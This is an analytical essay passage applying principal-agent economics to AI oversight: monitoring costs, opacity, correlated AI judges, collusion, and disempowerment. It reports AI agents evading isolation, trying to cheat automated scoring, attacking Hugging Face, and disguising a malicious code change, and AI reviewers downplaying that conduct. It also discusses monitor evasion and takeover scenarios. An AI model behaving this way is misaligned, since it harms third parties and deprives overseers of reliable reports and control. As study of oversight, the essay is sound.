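Trustees can protect a rich child from dishonest managers only if they have some chance of finding out what the managers are doing. The owner in the salesman example had no such chance, so she paid for results. Many principals can also monitor the agent directly through audits, inspections or supervisors. The chance that these checks catch him cheating determines how much it costs to keep him honest.

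### The price of honesty

Suppose a warehouse manager can steal goods worth G. The owner catches a thief with probability q, and then takes back the goods and sacks him. His job is worth R more to him than his next best option, so R is his agency rent. If he is honest he keeps R. If he steals, he keeps both G and R when he gets away with it and nothing when he doesn't. He therefore stays honest if

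R ≥ (1 − q) × (G + R)

which means that the smallest rent that keeps him honest is

R = (1 − q) × G / q

Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed the idea behind this formula in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. They considered deterring bribery by paying officials enough that a corrupt official would have something to lose. The table shows the rent when G is 100.

| Chance of catching a thief | Rent that keeps him honest | Owner's average loss if she pays no rent |
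|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 90 |

The last column assumes that a theft costs the owner exactly what the manager gains. She then does better to tolerate theft than to pay for honesty, and her loss never exceeds 100. Paying makes sense only when a theft would cost her more than G / q, which is 1,000 in the bottom row. If the manager could steal a part that keeps her factory running, and losing it would cost her 10,000, a rent of 900 would prevent an average loss of 9,000.

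The formula supports Hanson's guess that losses grow in proportion to the stakes, but only if q stays the same. In that case, doubling G doubles the rent. If the agent also becomes harder to catch, the rent grows much faster. For example, if G rises from 100 to 1,000 while q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the rent rises from 100 to 9,000. To hold the rent at 100 with G at 1,000, the owner would have to raise q to about 0.91.

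She also needs to know q. If she believes it is 0.5, she pays a rent of 100 and expects honesty. If it is really 0.1, the manager can expect 0.9 × 200 = 180 from stealing, so he steals, and she loses both the rent and the goods. She may take a long time to discover her mistake because she catches only one theft in ten.

### Why firms don't rely on heavy penalties

The owner could remove the manager's rent by requiring a deposit that he loses if she catches him stealing, just as a fine removed the salesman's rent. In the formula, each unit of deposit replaces one unit of rent. Even with q at 0.1, a deposit of 900 would keep him honest at no cost to her. Economists have therefore asked why anyone spends much on monitoring, when a very small chance of detection and a very large penalty should deter people more cheaply.

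Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, found that real firms monitor workers heavily instead of relying on occasional checks and severe punishment. About 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and many firms checked every expense claim. Workers may not have enough cash for a large deposit that they would lose if caught cheating, but this doesn't explain why firms rarely take even a small one. Workers may also fear that a dishonest employer will accuse them falsely and keep the money. Dickens and colleagues thought the most plausible explanations were that the law restricts penalties in contracts and that harsh punishment damages morale.

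Neither explanation obviously applies to AI systems, but heavy penalties may still be unavailable. A system that owns nothing can't pay a deposit. Its operators can threaten to switch it off, retrain it or give it less responsibility, but these threats deter it only if it cares about what it would lose. Developers can penalise bad behaviour during training only if they detect it. People who delegate to AI may therefore depend on monitoring even more than employers do.

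Monitoring also matters more when an agent can do a lot of harm for little gain. Dickens and colleagues describe the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant, which had to close because its operators kept falling asleep in the control room. The operators gained only some sleep, but the owners were spending about $14 million a month on replacement power and expected the closure to last more than 20 months, which would bring the total to at least $280 million.

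A supervisor who wakes a sleeping operator prevents an accident even if the operator isn't afraid of losing his job. Monitoring may work the same way on an AI system that pursues a bad proxy, since the system has no temptation to resist and the rent formula doesn't apply. A reviewer who stops nine out of ten equally harmful actions before they take effect still prevents nine tenths of the harm.

### Agents who choose to be hard to monitor

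So far we have treated q as a feature of the job, but agents can sometimes make their own work harder to follow. *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents* (Biais and Landier, 2013) models agents who do this deliberately. In each period a new investor and a new fund manager enter the market, and both stay for two periods. Before being hired, the manager chooses how complex and opaque to make his investment methods. With more opaque methods, he could take more of the business for himself if he left, so the investor has to pay him more to stay.

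Biais and Landier show that competition from older managers with simpler methods slows this process but doesn't prevent it. The investor can motivate a young manager more cheaply, because one payment promised for the end of the second period gives him a reason to behave in both. An older manager has only one period left, and the investor would have to match a payment that another firm has already promised him.

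Suppose an investor earns 100 per period by herself and 120 with a manager, and money next period is worth half as much to her as money today. Over two periods, investing alone is worth 100 + 50 = 150 and investing with a manager 120 + 60 = 180, before his pay. If the first manager's rent is 3, the second can choose methods that earn him 6. To avoid him, the investor would have to hire the first manager for 3 now and someone else for 6 next period, which is worth 3 today. The total is also 6, so she may as well hire the second manager. By the same reasoning, the third manager can get 12.

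| Manager | Rent | Investor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 177 |
| Second | 6 | 174 |
| Third | 12 | 168 |
| Fourth | 24 | 156 |
| Fifth and later | 30 | 150 |

Rents double in this example even though the managers are no more productive and the investors know exactly what is happening. Rents grow even faster in versions where investors postpone more of the pay. They stop growing at 30 because the investor would otherwise manage the money herself. The loss therefore has a limit in this model, as Hanson argues, but that limit is the entire benefit of delegating. It would be higher if the investor earned less by investing alone.

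Biais and Landier thought their model fitted finance. They cite research showing that managers in finance earned about as much as those elsewhere in 1980 but 70% more than comparable managers by 2006, and that their work had become much more complex. The model predicts this, but finance may also have paid more for other reasons, such as greater demand for talent.

In the original model, complexity is pure waste. The version published seven years later, *Endogenous Agency Problems and the Dynamics of Rents* (2020), allows more complex work to be more productive, but managers still make it more complex than is best for investors or society.

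The model also has a regulator that sets a limit on complexity and inspects managers at random. With the numbers above, a manager who ignores a permanent limit can earn at most 1.5 times as much as one who obeys it. He therefore obeys if his chance of being inspected and barred from working is at least one in three, and inspecting less often has no effect. The regulator may do best to do nothing for several periods and then crack down, because complexity returns only gradually, but the longer it waits, the more managers it has to inspect.

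Only some of this applies well to AI. AI systems don't choose their own design before anyone hires them, and nobody pays them at the end of a career. But developers do choose how easy their systems are to follow, and they may accept less legible designs because these are cheaper or more capable. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used a more efficient design, the looped Transformer, in its new model GPT-6 Astra. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

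Older AI models would restrain newer ones roughly as older managers restrain newer managers. Suppose a customer gets 100 from an older model and loses 5 on average through misconduct she can't detect. A newer, less legible model is worth 130 to her before any such losses. She will switch as long as she expects to lose less than 35, so she would accept nearly seven times the original loss. If she estimates the loss correctly, switching leaves her no worse off. But the developer can't promise that she will, since the new model is harder to monitor, and the misconduct may also harm people who had no say in her decision.

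### Who watches the monitors

Christiano's influence-seeking systems also fit the honesty formula. Their rent is the influence they expect to gain by continuing to behave well, and good behaviour serves them better as long as people can catch them and take that influence away. Once people could no longer recover from a failure, a system would risk little by seizing control. In the formula, as q approaches zero, the rent needed to keep the system honest grows without limit.

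Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* that overseers must out-think influence-seeking systems to suppress them, so if AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the monitors must be automated too. Training could make those monitors influence-seeking for the same reasons as the systems they watch. A monitor that notices 90% of thefts but reports only half of those lowers q to 0.45, which raises the rent in the first row of the table from 11 to 122.

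An economist could reply that an auditor doesn't need to be cleverer than the people she audits. She may know less about business than the manager but still notice that the goods in his warehouse don't match his records. Principals can also check on an AI system in ways that no employer can check on a person. They can record every message it sends and every command it runs, and they can inspect its internal calculations, although researchers understand these only partly. Human workers resist close surveillance, and Dickens and colleagues mention attempts in Congress to restrict monitoring by computer, but principals can watch an AI system all day without such a dispute.

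Principals can also test many copies of an AI system. An owner can't send her salesman to the same customer 300 times to see what he does, but she can give 300 copies of the system the same task. If the system steals in 1% of attempts, she has a 95% chance of seeing at least one theft. This is a much better test than any available to Cotra's eight-year-old, provided the owner would recognise the theft and the system behaves the same way in a test as at work.

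Rauba and colleagues consider a similar objection, that AI systems could fully observe one another and so remove the problem of hidden information. They answer that a supervisor who could read another model's internal state might still be unable to tell what it intended. They also doubt that anyone could afford to observe everything:

- A human supervisor may need longer to check the work than to do it, especially as AI systems take on longer tasks. The reasoning a model writes down may not be the real basis for its decision.
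- An AI supervisor can work for as long as necessary, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Language models also tend to lose track of information in long texts, and several agents working together may produce far more than one supervisor can read.

Rauba and colleagues add that if monitoring cost nothing, there would be little reason to delegate. That goes too far, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A customer can see whether a locksmith has opened her door without knowing how to open it herself. The honesty formula also doesn't require the principal to see everything. If the rent is 100 and the agent could take 100, a one-in-two chance of detection is enough. Several supervisors could each read part of the record.

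Full observation matters more when an agent waits for a better opportunity. Rauba and colleagues distinguish an AI system that secretly acts against its principal now, an ordinary case of hidden action, from one that hides its aims until people trust it with more. They treat the second as hidden information, as when the seller of a used car conceals its faults. An agent with a rent of 100 and a q of 0.5 will turn down every chance to steal less than 100, then take the first chance to steal more. Its record of honesty would be genuine, but the principal could learn very little from it about what the agent would do with larger sums.

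Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for agency problems, might fail for AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has to decide what the agent may do, how often it must ask permission and how to find out whether it is acting ethically. Kolt concludes that governing such agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make their activities more visible.

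An agent's speed makes one-off misconduct harder to catch than repeated misconduct. Suppose the retail agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person checks 20 of them at random. She has a 2% chance of seeing any particular action. If the agent cheats 100 customers in that hour, she has an 88% chance of seeing at least one case. If it sends all the money to the wrong account in a single transfer, she will probably miss it. She could require her approval for large transfers, but this kind of safeguard works only if she knows in advance which actions are dangerous.

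### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had weaker language models try to catch or restrain stronger ones in four games. They measured general ability on a scale like chess ratings, where a player 400 points behind would expect to win about one game in eleven. The table shows their estimates of how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap. The last column is the rent from the honesty formula with G at 100, if we treat the success rate as q.

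| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate | Implied rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | 93 |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% | 641 |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | 900 |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% | 964 |

These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Success rates fall further as the gap widens, which supports Christiano's view that overseers need to keep up with the systems they watch. But the rates also depend heavily on the task. The judge of a debate succeeds about five times as often as the monitor in the wargame, so a principal who can choose how to check an agent's work may be able to offset part of the gap.

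The games are a rough guide to real oversight. The flaws in the programs were simpler than those in real attacks and often obvious to people. In the wargame, the models only described what they would do, and a third model decided the outcome. The overseers also had no long record of the agent's conduct and could not test copies of it, so the figures leave out some advantages that an economist would mention.

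Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one software company after it set a target of doubling output. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so the company kept up by letting more changes through without human review.

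The study estimated that AI use had increased pull requests per developer by a factor of 1.8 and changes that developers later had to undo by a factor of only 1.4, so quality does not seem to have collapsed. Reviewers still checked AI-written code, which received about 9% more human comments than other code and took about 22% longer to go from submission to approval.

This is good news for the company, and it fits the economist's expectation that principals drop checks they don't need. But developers undo a change only when somebody notices a problem, so the figure is better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about conduct that an agent has reason to hide. Christiano's question about who checks the monitors also applies to the AI reviewers, which may make the same errors as the AI that wrote the code.

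The decline in human review is less clear across a wider range of projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests in each quarter since early 2024. By the end of that period, 17% showed traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of the other pull requests throughout. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor instead of counting every pull request equally. A small number of prolific contributors may therefore account for much of the difference.

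The review rate fell from about 50% to below 30% for one group of contributors, whom the study calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many AI agents at once. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI. Formal reviews may therefore catch less than they used to, even where people still review the same share of work.

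Many AI models work through a problem in words before they act. Researchers call this written reasoning a *chain of thought*, and it has been one of the most useful things to monitor. An employer gets no comparable record of a salesman's reasoning. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that reading these chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour.

That advantage has shrunk. The official documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought compared with earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It based this mainly on tests in which researchers told the model to try, and it had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside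 ordinary text.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Hanson could cite Astra as a more capable agent that causes less trouble. A principal may reasonably prefer an agent that is harder to monitor if it misbehaves less often. But she learns how often it misbehaves partly by monitoring it, so as q falls, she has less reason to trust a low count of violations. The count is more convincing when violations leave traces outside the model's reasoning, such as a forbidden command in a log.

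## Many copies of a few models

A principal who can't follow an agent's work can still make several agents compete for the job. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson suggested that competition might keep AI agents' rents low, because an AI system is much easier to copy than a skilled worker. They quoted Biais and Landier's remark that a principal who auctioned a job among otherwise identical agents could pick the one with the smallest incentive problem, and so the smallest rent. But copies may make the same mistakes, or help one another at the principal's expense.

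### Bidding for the job

Suppose the owner of a firm wants an AI agent to reorganise her records. The job is worth 200 to her and will cost the agent either 40 or 80 in computing power, with equal probability. An agent can tell which by looking at the records, but she can't. If only one agent is available, her best offer is 80, because at 40 it would turn the job down half the time. When the job costs only 40, the agent keeps the other 40 as rent.

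Now suppose two copies of the agent bid for the job. Both face the same cost, so if that cost is 40, they can undercut each other until the price falls to 40 and the rent disappears. Human contractors rarely compete this closely. If one contractor could do the job for 40 and his nearest rival needed 80, he could bid just under 80 and keep nearly all the rent.

The auction works here because the rent came from hidden information. It helps less with hidden action, because copies of one model, like identical salesmen, all need the same bonus. To find an agent with a smaller incentive problem, the owner has to invite a different model to bid.

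Copies can still help her judge an agent's effort. If she sends one salesman and he comes back without an order, she can't tell whether he was lazy or the market was bad. If she sends two to similar customers and only one wins an order, she has some reason to suspect the other. But if both skip their preparation, their results look alike and she may blame the market. Two people would have to agree to do this, while two copies of a model might do it because they respond to the same situation in the same way.

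### Copies that don't compete

The two bidders could also both ask for 80 and share the rent of 40. Each would then be tempted to bid 79 and take 39, but the other could retaliate by undercutting it on later jobs. Sharing is worth 20 a job to each bidder, so if they expect at least two such jobs, neither gains by cheating. With ten bidders, each one's share is only 4, and they would need to expect at least ten such jobs. Economists therefore usually expect collusion to become harder as the number of bidders grows, which supports Hanson's argument.

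This assumes that each bidder cares about its own share. If the copies care only about how much they gain together, none of them has a reason to bid 79, and ten copies are no better for the owner than one. A principal who counts copies may therefore overestimate how much they compete. Nobody knows in general whether copies of a model would care only about their joint gain, and developers may be able to influence this through training.

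Two of the aggravating factors that Hanson lists in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* apply to copies. He wrote that agency is harder when agents are more unusual and when they can coordinate more easily. Copies are not more unusual, which makes agency easier, but they can probably coordinate more easily, which makes it harder.

Experiments with pricing programs show that collusion doesn't require an explicit agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated markets in which sellers' programs learned to set prices by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. With two sellers, profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then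 gradually returned to high prices. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but did not disappear.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would be far too slow in most real markets. Language models start with much more knowledge. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions substantially changed those prices.

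Pricing programs do not always collude. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing* (2021) that prices stayed near the competitive level when programs learned from what they would have earned at other prices as well as from what they earned at the price they charged. Whether agents collude therefore depends on how the developer builds them as well as on how many there are.

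In all these experiments, the agents served their own principals well and the customers lost. An owner who invites AI agents to bid for her work is in the same position as those customers.

Agents might also stop bidding separately. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai suggested that AI systems could avoid the coordination costs that people have by merging their goals or becoming clones of one another. Companies run by AI could then grow much larger before they became inefficient. Dai expected some countries to forbid such mergers and others to allow them to get ahead, and expected this to end with a single AI controlling the whole economy and turning against people. Christiano replied that this would make the risks he had described worse without changing their broad outline.

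A merger leaves the owner with fewer rival bidders. Dai noted that systems without explicit goals might find it harder to coordinate, and today's language models have no written list of goals that two of them could combine. But copies of one model don't need to merge, because they already share whatever goals they have.

### Paying a supervisor to tell the truth

Instead of relying on rival bidders, the owner could hire an inspector to find out what the job really costs. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1986) studied what happens when the agent can bribe the inspector. In his model, the inspector can hide evidence but can't invent it.

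Suppose the owner has one agent, and the inspector always finds proof when the job costs 40. If the inspector is honest, his proof lets her pay the agent 40 instead of 80. That would take away the agent's rent of 40, so the agent is willing to pay the inspector up to 40 to keep quiet, a deal economists call a *side contract*. To prevent it, the owner has to promise the inspector at least 40 for the proof, which uses up the 40 she would have saved.

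Tirole showed that the principal never needs to put up with bribes. Whatever she could achieve with a contract that leads to bribery, she can also achieve with one that makes it pointless. But she has to make the inspector's pay depend on what he reports, and her cost depends on the circumstances:

- If bribes are risky, the inspector may value each dollar of a bribe at only 50 cents. A reward of 20 is then enough, and she keeps half the saving.
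- If the inspector earns a salary, she can lower it. He will find proof half the time, so a reward of 40 is worth 20 to him on average, and a salary 20 lower leaves him no worse off. She then keeps the full benefit of having him, as long as he doesn't mind the risk.
- If she has five inspectors who all find the proof, she can promise 9 to whichever of them reports first. The agent would have to pay each of them 9 to keep quiet, or 45 in total, which is more than its rent. She pays 9 and saves 31.

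None of these measures would help much if the agent and its inspectors were copies with the same aims. The agent wouldn't need to bribe the inspectors, so the owner couldn't rely on risk to make a bribe worth less to them. Nor could she lower the salary of a system that isn't paid one. If the five inspectors want the agent to have the 40, none of them will report it for a reward of 9. The owner would need inspectors whose interests differ from the agent's, and she might try another company's model.

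### Mistakes in common

An inspector with no wish to protect the agent may still overlook the same things the agent does. Suppose three AI systems check a piece of software and each misses a tenth of the faults. If their misses are independent, one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If the systems are identical, they all miss the same faults, and one in ten gets through, as it would with a single system.

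Most real cases lie in between. A simple way to represent them is to suppose that the three checkers act as a single checker on some proportion of the faults and independently on the rest. That proportion is then the correlation between their misses. The table shows the results for several values of this proportion.

| Correlation | Chance that a second checker misses what the first missed | Faults that get past all three |
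|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.21 | 29% | 2.2% |
| 0.56 | 60% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.21, even a hundred checkers would let through 2.1% of faults, because on those faults they all count as one.

The two middle values come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. They tested ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of instruction each, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between errors. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

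n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and by the same formula a thousand would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure for a panel of nine, between 2.0 and 2.4.

More accurate models had more of their errors in common. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each model was right about 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93% of the time. Leading models from different companies had about as many errors in common as models from the same company.

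Earlier studies found the same pattern in many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

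Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on a version of the test with known answers (51% against 41%). Like the bribe in Tirole's model, this bias makes the agent's work look better than it is, but the agent doesn't have to offer anything.

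These correlations may be somewhat too high, because when the answer key is wrong, models that all answer correctly appear to make the same mistake. Suppose each question has two options, 4% of the key's answers are wrong, and the models really err 4% of the time, independently. Their measured errors would then have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors in the labels could distort their estimates. They also checked whether the models were just failing on the same hard questions, and allowing for difficulty hardly changed the correlation among the leading models on their main test.

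People also make the same mistakes as one another, for example when they were trained the same way, and most of these studies don't compare the models with a group of human experts. But Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do.

An owner could respond by mixing strong models with weaker ones. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was the most accurate on one of the two tests, but on the other, the three leading models did better without the others. Using another kind of AI may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and AI judges of a different type,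 although it tested only two of that type.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of what principals lose. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the legal questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A client who asked all 15 might mistake their agreement for confirmation that the answer was right.

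### Failures that reach many principals at once

Shared errors also affect how losses spread across principals. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with only 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. The firms may have been right to reject some of those applicants as unsuitable, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other places to apply.

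Suppose 1,000 companies rely on AI agents, and each company has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail each year, and hardly ever more than 20. If every company uses copies of one model and the copies all fail together, there are usually no failures, but one year in a hundred all 1,000 companies fail. The average loss per company is the same in both cases, provided a failure does the same damage whether or not other companies fail.

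Most agency models concern one principal and one agent, so they wouldn't distinguish isolated failures from correlated ones. Hanson could be right about the size of agency costs in each company and still miss the danger of a correlated failure. A company that fails alone can usually turn to others for supplies, staff or credit, whereas in Christiano's scenario people can't recover because too many systems fail at the same time. Many years without such a failure would also make the risk hard to see.

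### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks coordinated with one another, even though OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

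About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed because of faults in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat the automated scoring. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the scoring worked.

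The agents divided up the work. One sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods, and other agents passed its assignments on. Some ran experiments that might inform the rest but could ruin their own chances of completing their task. They sometimes had little to lose, since recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. But the agents helped without pay or an enforceable contract, which human colluders often need.

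About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions, but they wanted to help their "peers" and thought the research would be useful.

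None of the agents seems to have reported the others. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, quotes three that considered warning people and reports that METR found no evidence that any of them tried. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. In the inspection example, a small reward was enough to break up a group of five. OpenAI had not offered these agents anything for reporting misconduct, so we can't tell from the incident whether a reward would have worked.

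The agents coordinated imperfectly, duplicating one another's work and sometimes coming into conflict. During the period Wijk and colleagues examined, they never found a general way to fool the scoring, partly because they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had not built. The investigators believed a simpler form of cheating, which the agents had discovered within hours, would have worked.

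The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale even when their principal tries to keep them apart, but much weaker evidence about whether they would compete for work. Each agent had its own task, so it lost little by helping another unless that meant running a risky experiment, whereas a bidder who helps a rival may lose the job. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their behaviour. If so, different training might prevent it.

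It was also a single evaluation at one developer, with some safeguards deliberately switched off and many tasks that the agents could not complete honestly. The 90% figure covers only agents that had already joined the unauthorised discussion, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have acted more harmfully in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have improvised similar message boards, so the tendency to communicate is probably not unique to OpenAI's models.

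Most of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which was neither the agents' principal nor a party to the test. The agents stood to gain only a better score. As with the leaked designs, a study that measured only the agents' rent would miss most of the damage.

The investigators had to rely on a model that might cover for the agents they were studying. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and only six days at OpenAI, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. These copies often adopted the agents' point of view. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as an innocent one, and the copy reviewing it failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy then suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious.

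Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the copies were lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thought that would probably change with future models. Another company's model might have had less reason to side with the agents, but it could still have missed some of the same things.

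## When no human can do the job instead

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could have tried another company's model, but hiring people to read every transcript was hardly realistic. The principal in economists' models usually has more choice. Her *outside option*, which is what she gets if she doesn't delegate or hires someone else, limits how much she can lose by relying on any agent.

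### What the alternative is worth

Suppose the owner of a haulage firm uses an AI system to plan her lorries' routes. A completely loyal system would earn her 200 a year, while human planners would earn her 160. If the system's errors and misconduct cost her more than 40, she'll go back to human planners. As long as she knows what the system is costing her, she never has to settle for less than 160.

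Now suppose her competitors all use AI too, and customers pay less for haulage. A loyal system would earn her 120, but with human planners she would lose 20 because their wages exceed what their work brings in. Her best alternative to the system is to close the firm and earn nothing. The system can now cost her up to 120 before she gives it up, so she may keep almost nothing, even though the firm used to earn her at least 160.

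She could still replace the system with another. If she would lose only 10 to a rival system's errors and misconduct, she won't accept losing more than 10 with the one she has. But if every system on sale has the same fault and she would lose 90 with any of them, she keeps 30 whichever she picks. Competition between AI systems therefore protects her only if some of them behave better than others.

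Wages can fall, so people who are worse than AI at everything may still find work if their wages are low enough. If the planners accepted 30 less, they would earn the owner 10 instead of losing her 20. But people have to live on their wages, and a planner who takes an hour over a decision that competitors make in a second may not be worth hiring at any wage. Even if the owner could hire the planners for 30 less, an alternative worth 10 would protect her much less than one worth 160.

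The human alternative may disappear even sooner if people stop learning the work. Firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace, even before it can replace them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If nobody trains as a route planner for ten years, the owner can't replace the system with a person at short notice.

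### The king next door

In Christiano's reply to Hanson, the child ruler is in much the same position once a neighboring king has smarter advisers. Hanson asked for a model in which both rivals end up worse off, and a very simple game is such a model.

Suppose each ruler can either delegate fully to the advisers or restrain them by approving only plans the ruler understands. The table gives the child's payoff first and the king's second.

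| | King restrains | King delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Child restrains | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| Child delegates | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If the king restrains his advisers, the child gets 12 by delegating and 10 by restraining. If the king delegates, the child gets 6 by delegating and 4 by restraining. The child therefore does better by delegating whatever the king does, and the same is true for the king. Neither ruler makes a mistake or is deceived, yet both delegate and get 6, when they could have had 10 each by restraining. Both would have stayed at 10 if nobody had been clever enough to run a kingdom for them, so more capable advisers have made them both worse off.

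This example proves that the outcome Christiano described is possible, but how likely it is depends on the real payoffs, which nobody has measured. The payoffs in the example would arise if delegating took 6 from the neighbour and left the delegator 4 worse off at home. The delegator might, for instance, lose 7 through the advisers' misconduct and gain 3 from better government. A ruler without a neighbour would then refuse to delegate, because the 7 lost exceeds the 3 gained, but a ruler with a neighbour would accept losing up to 9 through misconduct, which is the 3 gained at home plus the 6 at stake between the kingdoms.

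Rivalry therefore explains why a well-informed principal might accept an agent who does more harm than good, but not why the agent does so much harm. If the advisers' misconduct lowered each ruler's payoff by only 1, which is closer to the modest losses Hanson expects, both rulers would delegate and get 12 each. Smarter advisers would then benefit both rulers, as he suspected. Perfectly loyal advisers could also leave both rulers with 6 if each ruler had to spend 7 on weapons the advisers recommended, but that would be an arms race rather than an agency problem.

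### Institutions that need people

Citizens also depend on their outside options when they deal with governments. Besides voting, they can refuse to work, pay taxes or fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people reasonably well largely because the institutions need them. States that wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocrats need enough of the population to go along with them.

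Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to weaken as AI takes over people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies that insist on close human oversight can spend less on influencing the law, and they may lose to companies without it. None of this requires an AI system to seek power. People might become richer while losing their influence, or they might eventually struggle to afford land and energy that AI systems can use more profitably.

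The argument is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, we have never seen institutions that could do without people. Pensioners offer a partial comparison. Governments support them although most no longer work, which suggests that votes and social norms have some influence. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and the state still needs those workers.

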